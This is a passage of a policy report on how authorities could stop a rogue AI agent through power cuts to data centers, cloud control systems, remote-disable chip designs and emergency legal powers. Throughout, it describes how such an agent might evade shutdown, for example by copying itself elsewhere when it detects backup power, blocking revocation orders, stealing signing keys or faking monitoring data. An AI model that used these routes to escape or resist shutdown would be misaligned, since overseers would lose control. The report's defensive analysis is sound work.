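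An agent can switch domains easily, but it cannot create a rack of accelerators, and copying a large model over an ordinary connection takes hours. Targeted measures should therefore work best against a campaign that relies on a large model in a few data centers. They would be much weaker against a small, openly available model like the one in Guan and colleagues' worm, which needed only one GPU.

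Defenders can shorten the preparation by settling contacts and permissions in advance. After Conficker, ICANN created an expedited process that lets registries for endings such as .com request a waiver of contract terms during an emergency. It also began looking for a security contact at each national registry, because some of the contact details it used in 2009 were wrong.

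## Power failures and outages: what they show about stopping data centers

When responders cannot revoke an agent's accounts or block a service it depends on, they may have to stop the data center it runs in. This is hard because engineers design data centers to keep running through almost any failure. Power faults, a fire and software errors have still disconnected or stopped data centers in recent years, and these accidents are the best available evidence on which measures would work.

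### How a data center stays on

A large data center gets its electricity from a high-voltage line through a substation, which lowers the voltage. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the servers to batteries the moment the grid voltage drops. The batteries only cover a brief disturbance or the gap until diesel generators start, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which generates electricity for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start.

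Batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and generators start within about a minute. Many sites store enough fuel for one or two days at full load, and deliveries can keep the generators running much longer. The table gives typical times, though sites vary widely.

| Measure | Who acts | Time until the servers stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the grid | Utility | 1 to 2 days, longer with fuel deliveries | Batteries and generators take over |
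| Disconnecting the grid and stopping the generators | Utility and people on site | 5 to 15 minutes | Somebody has to get into the site |
| Emergency power-off button | Site staff | Seconds | Usually covers one room, and some sites have none |
| Orderly shutdown by software | Tenant or cloud company | Minutes for one server, hours for a site | The agent may control the software |
| Shutting off on-site gas turbines | Site staff or gas supplier | Minutes, plus any backup time | Generators or the grid may take over |
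| Cutting the fiber | Site staff or network companies | Servers keep running, but go offline within minutes | A large site has several cables and entry points |

The emergency button exists mainly to protect firefighters from live equipment. It works quickly because it disconnects the servers from both the grid and the batteries, but the sudden loss of power can corrupt files. An orderly shutdown avoids this by stopping applications first, then databases and storage. It also preserves more evidence for investigators, but it gives the agent more time to react.

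Responders should also cut the fiber before the power. If the utility cuts grid power first, an agent with access to the building's monitoring software could detect the switch to backup power and copy itself elsewhere while the generators run.

### Backup power in northern Virginia

Colgan and colleagues list on-site backup power as one of five obstacles to a shutdown order. Their white paper mentions two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Two well-documented events in northern Virginia fit this description.

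At about 7 p.m. local time on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against voltage surges failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. The fault persisted, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time. NERC found that some data centers count such dips. After three dips in a minute, their controls typically move the whole site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand.

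The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand that evening, all of it from data centers, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that about 60 sites disconnected.

A much larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, after a cable pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, the most that PJM, the regional grid operator, has ever experienced. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports a third event, on February 17, 2025,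 which PJM put at about 1,500 megawatts and NERC's chief engineer at 1,800.

These events are strong evidence that dozens of data centers can switch to backup power within seconds, without anyone deciding to. They are weaker evidence of how long backup power would last, because no utility had cut the sites off and their operators could return them to the grid whenever they chose. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports a longer test in July 2026, when a small Virginia data center ran on diesel generators after its on-site gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

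An operator could also stretch its fuel. A site with enough for 48 hours at full load might run for about eight days if it switched off three-quarters of its servers and the generators it no longer needed. A campaign that doubled daily would grow 256-fold in that time. Cutting grid power is therefore least effective when responders would most need it, because an uncooperative operator can keep its generators running. A cooperative operator can stop the generators itself, so the utility's help is unnecessary.

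Some of the largest AI sites may be easier to stop because their chips have no backup power. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, so the owner may decide that backup power isn't worth the cost. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta had no on-site generators or UPS for its AI chips because the local grid was so reliable. Disconnecting that site from the grid should stop the chips almost at once.

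Other companies are moving in the opposite direction because they cannot get grid connections quickly enough. Axios cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, that use on-site generation as their main supply. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. To cut the power at such a site, responders would have to stop the gas supply and any backup generators, and a utility could do little to help. Officials may also be reluctant to act. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department has called a gas-powered xAI data center critical to national security.

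### A remote switch in Texas

Texas has created something close to a remote off switch for large data centers, though its purpose is to protect the power grid. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, covers customers that can draw 75 megawatts or more. New customers of that size must install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. ERCOT can also have large customers reduce their demand or switch to backup generators before cutoffs become necessary.

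Recent approvals add deadlines for individual sites. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that in May 2026 state regulators allowed a 760-megawatt campus next to a gas plant on condition that it could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. They set the same rule for two data centers beside a wind farm, and one of them must also shed its entire load. McEntush writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI.

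Thirty minutes would be fast enough against a campaign that doubled every hour, because it would grow by about 40 percent in that time. But a data center with backup power can meet the 30-minute condition without switching off any servers. The Texas rules are useful mainly because they require the equipment, contacts and procedures for a quick disconnection. To stop an AI, officials would also need a way to stop the backup generators, and the legal authority to use these arrangements outside a grid emergency.

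### When gigawatts vanish at once

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use. If a large amount of demand disappears, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause more disconnections.

In July 2026, a group of data centers disconnected from the grid, which pushed up the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and Spotlight PA (2026) cites a Reuters report that voltage disturbances extended to Chicago. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. It reported no significant effect on reliability.

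If PJM can withstand losing 3,800 megawatts without warning, it can probably withstand losing one campus of a few hundred megawatts in a planned shutdown. Stopping every data center in northern Virginia would be riskier. The peak loads of the two main clusters total about 6,400 megawatts by Dominion's figures, or 1.7 times the July loss. Grid operators could reduce the danger by stopping sites one at a time while power plants lowered their output, but this would take longer. It would also be harder when demand is low because, as Power Magazine points out, plants already at their minimum output cannot go lower. Texas has a smaller grid with only limited links to its neighbors, so an equal loss would have a larger effect there.

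NERC warns that large loads can also cause problems if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way. In May 2026 it issued a "level three" warning about data centers, which Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, calls historic. Future standards should keep data centers connected through minor faults, but a deliberate disconnection of several gigawatts would still remove just as much load from the grid.

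### Daejeon: 95 days to restart

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were replacing batteries for the uninterruptible power supply. The building was the main site of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for much of the government. Firefighters took 10 hours to contain the fire and nearly 22 to put it out, according to The Korea Times (2025).

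The fire directly damaged 96 systems. Officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Daejeon is a rare case of an operator deliberately stopping most of a large data center in an emergency.

Officials took almost two weeks to establish how many systems they had stopped. On October 9 they corrected the number of affected systems from 647 to 709, of which only 27.2 percent (about 193) were working again, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. If the fire damaged only 96 systems, more than 400 undamaged ones were still offline after 13 days.

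By October 31, all 40 top-priority systems and 89 percent of the total were back, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the last three returned on December 29 and that the government announced a full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire. Smoke, lost batteries and dependence on damaged systems probably caused much of the delay, so a site that stopped without a fire should restart faster. Even so, a data center switched off for an afternoon may not have everything working again by evening.

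The outage was so complete because many of the systems could not run anywhere else. The government was still developing a backup arrangement across several regions. Postal services, mobile identity cards and the national system for reporting infectious diseases failed, and officials used private messaging apps because their email was down. Officials also permanently lost 858 terabytes of working files. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups, but the shared drive with these files did not. An AI agent running only in this building would also have stopped.

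### How cloud software moves work elsewhere

Commercial cloud services are designed to avoid an outage like Daejeon's. A company can run copies of its program in several data centers, often in different regions. Software called a load balancer checks every few seconds whether each copy responds, and sends users' requests only to those that do. Another program, the orchestrator, keeps a set number of copies running. If the company has asked for ten and a power cut stops four, the orchestrator starts four more wherever it has spare machines, usually within minutes.

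The software responds to a deliberate shutdown the same way it responds to a breakdown. An agent set up like this would lose some capacity for a few minutes and then continue from another building. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* adds that queued tasks may still run after the model has stopped, because the agent has already passed them to other services. Shutting down the building would also interrupt other tenants, including any without a second site.

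To stop the agent everywhere, the cloud company would have to use its control system, the software that creates and manages customers' machines. It would first set the required number of copies to zero in every region, so the orchestrator doesn't replace the copies it stops. Then it would stop the running machines, revoke their credentials, freeze queued tasks and lock any stored copies of the model.

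Two outages in 2025 indicate how well a control system could stop data centers. On June 12, a faulty update reached Google Cloud's regions around the world within seconds and crashed the software that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. Engineers put a fix in place within about 40 minutes, but one large region needed almost three hours to recover because too many programs were restarting at once. On October 20, an automation error at Amazon erased the DNS entry for a database service in northern Virginia that many other services depended on. Staff restored the entry in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new machines in the region for about 14 hours.

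In both outages, virtual machines that were already running generally stayed on. A control system can reach a worldwide fleet in seconds, but if it only blocks new requests, existing copies of an agent keep running. To stop them, a command has to reach each machine they run on separately.

Cloud companies also have good reasons to prevent any command from reaching every region at once. After its outage, Google promised to distribute such data gradually, so that engineers could catch an error before it spread. An emergency stop would need an exception to this safeguard, and a mistake or an intruder could take down thousands of unrelated customers through the same exception. A company could require two people to approve the command, and could send it over a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

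The command also depends on a complete list of what to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to track down every known version of its own model. A cloud company would know less about its customers' programs, and it could not stop copies on a competitor's servers.

### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues also list the difficulty of locating the agent as an obstacle to a shutdown. Cloud customers usually choose a region instead of a building, so even the firm that deployed an agent may not know which building it runs in. The cloud company can trace an account to particular machines. The owner of a colocation data center can see how much power a tenant uses but not which programs it runs. An agent that sends its traffic through other people's computers may also lead investigators to the wrong site.

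Training clusters are the easiest to find. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that work closely together, and the largest sites use hundreds of megawatts and need substations and cooling equipment that are visible from space. Brownstein reports in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* that Harvard-led researchers used satellite images to list 403 very large data centers in the United States. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa accounted for more than half of these centers' electricity use.

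But the list is already out of date. The researchers' data ended in April 2025, and their lead author told CBS News that the number of large sites had since more than doubled (*Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*). Owners also don't always volunteer information. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey on their resource use, according to McEntush, and developers often use code names while they look for land.

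NERC's draft rules would help by requiring data center owners and operators to register if their site uses at least 50 megawatts and connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. Officials could then have a current list of whom to call at each large site, but they would still need to know which site the agent was using.

Far more sites can run a finished model. A server with eight high-end AI chips can run many large models and uses roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes. The registration threshold is 5,000 times higher. Such a server could be in a university, a hospital or a rented rack, and no one could tell what it was running from a satellite image or an electricity bill.

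## Chip designs that could be disabled remotely

A server with eight AI chips in a rented rack is hard to find, and a utility or court cannot easily single it out. A switch inside the chips might stop the server even if no one knows where it is. Researchers have proposed several such switches, mostly to make smuggled American chips useless. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, says its products have no such switch.

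### Four ways to control a chip

A chip that can be disabled remotely must distinguish real instructions from forgeries. Usually, the controller signs each instruction with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign new instructions.

A revocation command is the simplest design. The controller sends a signed order and the chip stops, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen phone. This could take seconds, but the order has to reach the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places. An AI agent in control of a server could also block the order.

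With a renewable license, a chip stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding such licenses to existing chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software closest to the hardware. Each license is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is new and meant for it, and adds the allowance to a meter. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, an expired license might only slow the chip, which would hinder a rogue agent without stopping it.

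An attacker could defeat a firmware lock at only a few points, so Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small "security blocks" into the chip's circuits. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a license signed for that number, so no one can reuse an old license. Without a license, the block stops performing a small but essential task, such as directing data to the right part of the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

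Location checks use a key inside the chip to prove the chip's identity. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of the server. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, could not answer a Malaysian server in less than 25 milliseconds. A chip can fake a longer distance by delaying its reply, but not a shorter one.

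*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. This would make it harder to assemble an unauthorized cluster for training, but would do little against an agent whose model fits on one chip.

| Design | Key | Message | If the chip is offline | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation command | Controller's signing key | "Stop" | Chip keeps running | Seconds |
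| Renewable license | Controller's signing key | Permission for a limited amount of use | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Up to one license period, or longer if lightly used |
| Location check | Chip's identity key | Signed reply to a timed signal | Check fails, but the chip keeps running unless it also has a lock | Less than a second to check, no stop by itself |
| Connection limit | Keys that identify approved chips | Signed list of permitted connections | Existing limit stays in force | At once for new connections |

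A single device could enforce several of these rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-proof case. The processor could verify claims about how the chip is used, and its firmware could enforce rules. Governments could apply newly agreed limits through firmware updates instead of replacing the hardware, but whoever controlled the updates would have great power over the chips.

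### The delay built into a license

Suppose every chip needs a new license every 30 days and renews it at the last moment, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. If the authorities stop issuing licenses, one-thirtieth of the chips stop each day, so half are still running after 15 days and the last stop on day 30. A campaign that doubled daily could grow about 33,000-fold in 15 days if it found enough machines, so monthly licenses are far too slow to contain it.

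Shorter licenses stop chips sooner but make them depend more on the licensing service. The fourth column in the table shows how many chips would stop if that service failed for 14 hours, about as long as Amazon's customers had trouble starting machines in October 2025. The last column assumes that one renewal in a million fails for some other reason. In a training cluster, one stopped chip can interrupt work on thousands of others.

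| License period | Average delay | Longest delay | Chips stopped by a 14-hour outage | Average time between failed renewals, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2% | 8 years |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 58% | 100 days |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All | 4 days |

Operators could avoid most accidental stops by renewing early, but this would also give a rogue agent more time. If a chip renews its 30-day license every 15 days, it always has at least 15 days left, so a shorter outage won't stop it. But a rogue agent's chip would also keep running for at least 15 days after the authorities began refusing renewals, and for 22.5 days on average. Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough to restore communications, for example several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

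The 30-day limit could also be longer in practice. Petrie's designs measure use instead of calendar time, so an allowance that lasts 30 days at full load could last 60 days on a chip doing half as much work. His firmware version would ideally store several licenses to prevent interruptions. With two unused 30-day licenses in reserve, a chip could run at full load for up to 90 days after the last renewal.

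In the security-block design, by contrast, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If responders refused to issue new licenses, they would need to cut the power only briefly, because the chip could not restart afterwards. They would still have to cut the supply from batteries and generators.

Licenses would also change the effect of an internet shutdown. If chips needed daily licenses that could only be delivered over the internet, those in the isolated region would stop within about a day of full use. This would stop any rogue agent running offline on them, which a network cut alone cannot do, but it would also stop the chips that hospitals and defenders were using.

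### What exists, and what is still on paper

Location checks are the most developed of these designs. Researchers have demonstrated the signal-delay method on H100 chips, and its supporters say companies could install it as a software update. The H100 can already prove its identity and configuration to a remote computer, a feature Nvidia sells to customers who want to protect confidential data.

Nvidia also has a commercial monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026 and supports Nvidia's last three generations of data center chips. A program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the system at neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing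 power) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

Fleet Intelligence could help responders find the right building, but as described it cannot stop a chip. An agent with full control of a server might be able to disable the monitoring program or feed it false data, though the newer chips' cryptographic proofs should make this harder.

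The license designs are still proposals. Petrie expects firmware to be the quickest way to implement them, but it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Security blocks would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to reach most data centers.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop exporters from diverting advanced chips to China. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required companies to report credible information that a chip had been moved or tampered with. It would also have required the Commerce Department to consider additional security mechanisms later. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that this left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

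Later versions were more cautious. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Companies could use on-site audits, statements from a trusted company or timed location checks.

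Huizenga's amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area. It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. So even full compliance would not give officials an emergency stop, and the scheme would not cover data centers in northern Virginia.

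Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had cleared the Act for the final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

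### Nvidia's objections and China's suspicions

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a stolen key or a flaw in the switch could let an attacker disable many essential machines. The post compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged trust in the systems that used it.

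Foreign buyers may suspect that a chip has a remote off switch even when nobody has shown that it does. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature, which would not prove that the H20 contained them. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A government that suspects a backdoor has a good reason to buy or develop other chips that a foreign switch could not control.

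The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that a location check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It says the check would run as documented software under the owner's control and would locate a chip to within about 50 miles without reading its data or affecting its work. The group overstates the bill's protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's text says only that the Act does not direct the department to require them.

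This reply answers much of the objection to tracking, but it doesn't defend a switch that can stop an AI. Petrie comes closer. An attacker who defeated one security block would not unlock the whole chip. A faulty block could still stop a chip its owner is entitled to use, but Petrie thinks chipmakers can reduce this risk with methods they already use for other parts of a chip. All the blocks also depend on signing keys held elsewhere. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently.

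Petrie proposes reducing this danger by keeping backups in several countries or regions, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign. These precautions would make Nvidia's scenario less likely without ruling it out. They would also have to withstand the rogue AI, which could try to steal the keys to keep its own chips running or destroy the keys to stop the defenders' chips.

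### Chips without a switch

Companies have already sold many chips that have no remote off switch. A firmware update might add licensing to some of them, but the owners would have to install it, and smugglers or a rogue agent would try to avoid it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Legal exports could be much larger. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites congressional records showing that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though they may not all have arrived.

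The share of computing power without a switch could shrink fairly quickly as new chips are added. Petrie cites work finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, half of Nvidia's total computing power would have one after 10 months and three-quarters after 20. But the old chips would still work, and a campaign that needed only one server could use one of the many that contain them.

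American rules also have limited reach over chips that foreign companies design and make, such as Huawei's. They could cover AMD's, but the switch would have to work on several manufacturers' designs. Otherwise, an agent could move from a chip with the switch to one without it if its software ran on both.

Ordinary processors are a more lasting gap. Huizenga's amendment leaves out central processing units (the general-purpose processors in almost every computer) and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. A small model can run on a good laptop or gaming PC, though more slowly. A switch on data center chips could have affected the model in Guan and colleagues' worm, but a smaller model might avoid it by running on other hardware. Extending the switch to every laptop would give whoever controls it power over nearly all computing.

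### Export control and emergencies

Export controls can tolerate delays and gaps that an emergency response cannot. If a smuggled chip stops working after a month, its buyer has wasted most of the purchase price. Hendrycks and colleagues want their measures to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and do not expect perfect security. Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, while a rogue agent might need only eight.

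The agent may also be on chips that meet every export rule. They are in an approved country, their owner is a real company, and their licenses are valid. A location check would find nothing wrong, and an automatic licensing service would keep renewing the licenses. To use the service in an emergency, officials would need a rule for refusing renewals and a list of the chips to stop. Without a list, they could renew licenses only for owners who had recently checked their machines and let the rest expire. This would eventually stop undiscovered copies of the agent on licensed chips, which few other measures can do, but it would also stop many innocent users who could not complete the check in time.

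Some proposals do aim at an emergency stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" with which governments or international bodies could approve or refuse renewals for chips already in service, according to current risks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development, use "off switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI worldwide, of which chip controls would be only one part.

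Petrie leaves open who should decide, but suggests national regulators or countries that have joined an agreement. A chipmaker could probably act faster because it knows its products and customers, but few governments would want a foreign company to be able to switch off their data centers. Sharing the keys among several countries might make the system more acceptable.

The number of signatures a license requires affects both how hard it is to steal enough keys and how easily the chips can be shut down. If any three of five keyholders can issue a license, a thief needs three keys to keep the chips running, and the chips stop only if three holders refuse to sign. If all five must sign, theft becomes much harder, but a single holder can stop every chip by not signing.

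## Legal powers to order a disconnection

The owner of a network, a data center or a set of signing keys can usually disable it without a judge's permission. If the owner refuses, officials need a legal power to compel the owner to act. Legislators wrote most of these powers for wars, riots and electricity shortages. Some cover telecom networks, while others cover a single company's systems, a data center or the electricity supply.

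### American telecom networks

The broadest American power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency", but can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. The government must compensate the owners, and the wire power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

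Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the internet. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the related equipment and services. That seems to fit fiber-optic cables and the routers that connect them. In 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins argued that the section already gave the President nearly unchecked authority, and offered their cybersecurity bill as a narrower replacement. Others argue that Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and that judges are reluctant to find vast new powers in old statutes. No President has tested this by closing part of the internet.

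For a rogue AI, the war requirement is probably a bigger obstacle than the definition. An American company's runaway agent is not obviously a threat of war, though a President might proclaim one if the agent attacked military systems. A general emergency would be enough for the President to close mobile towers and satellite terminals, but that would hardly affect a data center connected by fiber. In 2020, Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden proposed the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have repealed much of the section, but Congress did not pass it.

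The United States also has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. Officials adopted it in 2006, after authorities cut mobile service in New York's tunnels in response to the London bombings. A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can request a shutdown in an area as small as one tunnel or as large as a metropolitan area. A federal coordination center asks the requester a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then contacts the carriers. Much of the text is secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let DHS withhold it.

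The procedure organizes a shutdown but does not create a legal duty to obey. It does include an agreed way to confirm that an order is real, which a plan against a rogue AI would also need. Without one, an AI that could imitate an official might order a shutdown of the defenders' own network.

### Britain, India and the European Union

One of British ministers' two main powers is section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which lets the Secretary of State direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's right to operate a network or service. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The provider must be given a chance to object, but this can happen after the suspension has started. Ministers can therefore act fairly quickly, though they would have to use the power against one provider after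 another.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader and lets the government make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament when an emergency threatens serious damage, including damage from the disruption of communications, energy or money supplies. The government could presumably use them to order data centers to close. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and can be made only if existing law would be too slow or too weak. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

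India's rules draw on much more experience with shutdowns. Its 2024 suspension rules, which replaced a 2017 version, let the national or a state home secretary suspend telecom services in a named area for up to 15 days. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official can sign the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Telecom companies must name staff who can receive orders at any time, and a committee reviews each suspension within five days.

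Some of these safeguards reflect the Supreme Court's 2020 judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a challenge to the Kashmir shutdown that began in August 2019. The judges held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. They ruled that the government must publish its shutdown orders, keep them proportionate, and not suspend the internet indefinitely. But they left officials to review the shutdown rather than ending it themselves. High-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021, more than a year after the judgment.

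In the European Union, national governments keep responsibility for national security, so an order to cut a country's networks would be based on national law. EU law provides some narrower powers. The open internet rules normally forbid providers from blocking traffic, except to comply with court orders or protect a network's security. Under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, national authorities can give important operators, including data centers, cloud companies and internet exchange points, binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it doesn't comply.

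### Necessity and proportionality

International human rights law allows governments to restrict communication only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and is necessary and proportionate. Officials should therefore choose the least harmful option that works. In 2011, experts on free expression from the United Nations and three regional organizations declared that shutting down the internet for whole populations can never be justified. They were writing about political shutdowns, and a court might treat a shutdown to stop a spreading AI attack on hospitals differently. The government would still have to show that the shutdown would help stop the attack.

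Two European cases suggest how judges would assess a disconnection order. A Turkish court wanted to block one website hosted on Google Sites, but the authorities blocked the whole service, saying they had no technical means to block only that site. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* that this violated freedom of expression. A government that blocked a cloud company's entire address range to stop one rented server would face a similar complaint. In 2024 France blocked TikTok for two weeks during riots in New Caledonia. Its highest administrative court later found the block illegal because the government had set no end date and had not first looked for a milder alternative.

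Proportionality does not require officials to try every milder measure first. If infections double every hour, a day spent on account suspensions could make a much larger disconnection necessary. But proportionality favors orders that cover a named area, expire on a set date and come with published reasons. The expiry dates could cause difficulties because cleaning up a serious intrusion often takes months, and a British government might need Parliament's approval several times.

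### A single company's systems

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block or regulate transactions and the use of property during a declared emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The Act might cover a foreign company's AI agent on an American server, but not an American company's agent on its own machines. It also excludes personal communications and informational material. In 2020, judges relied on those exclusions to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

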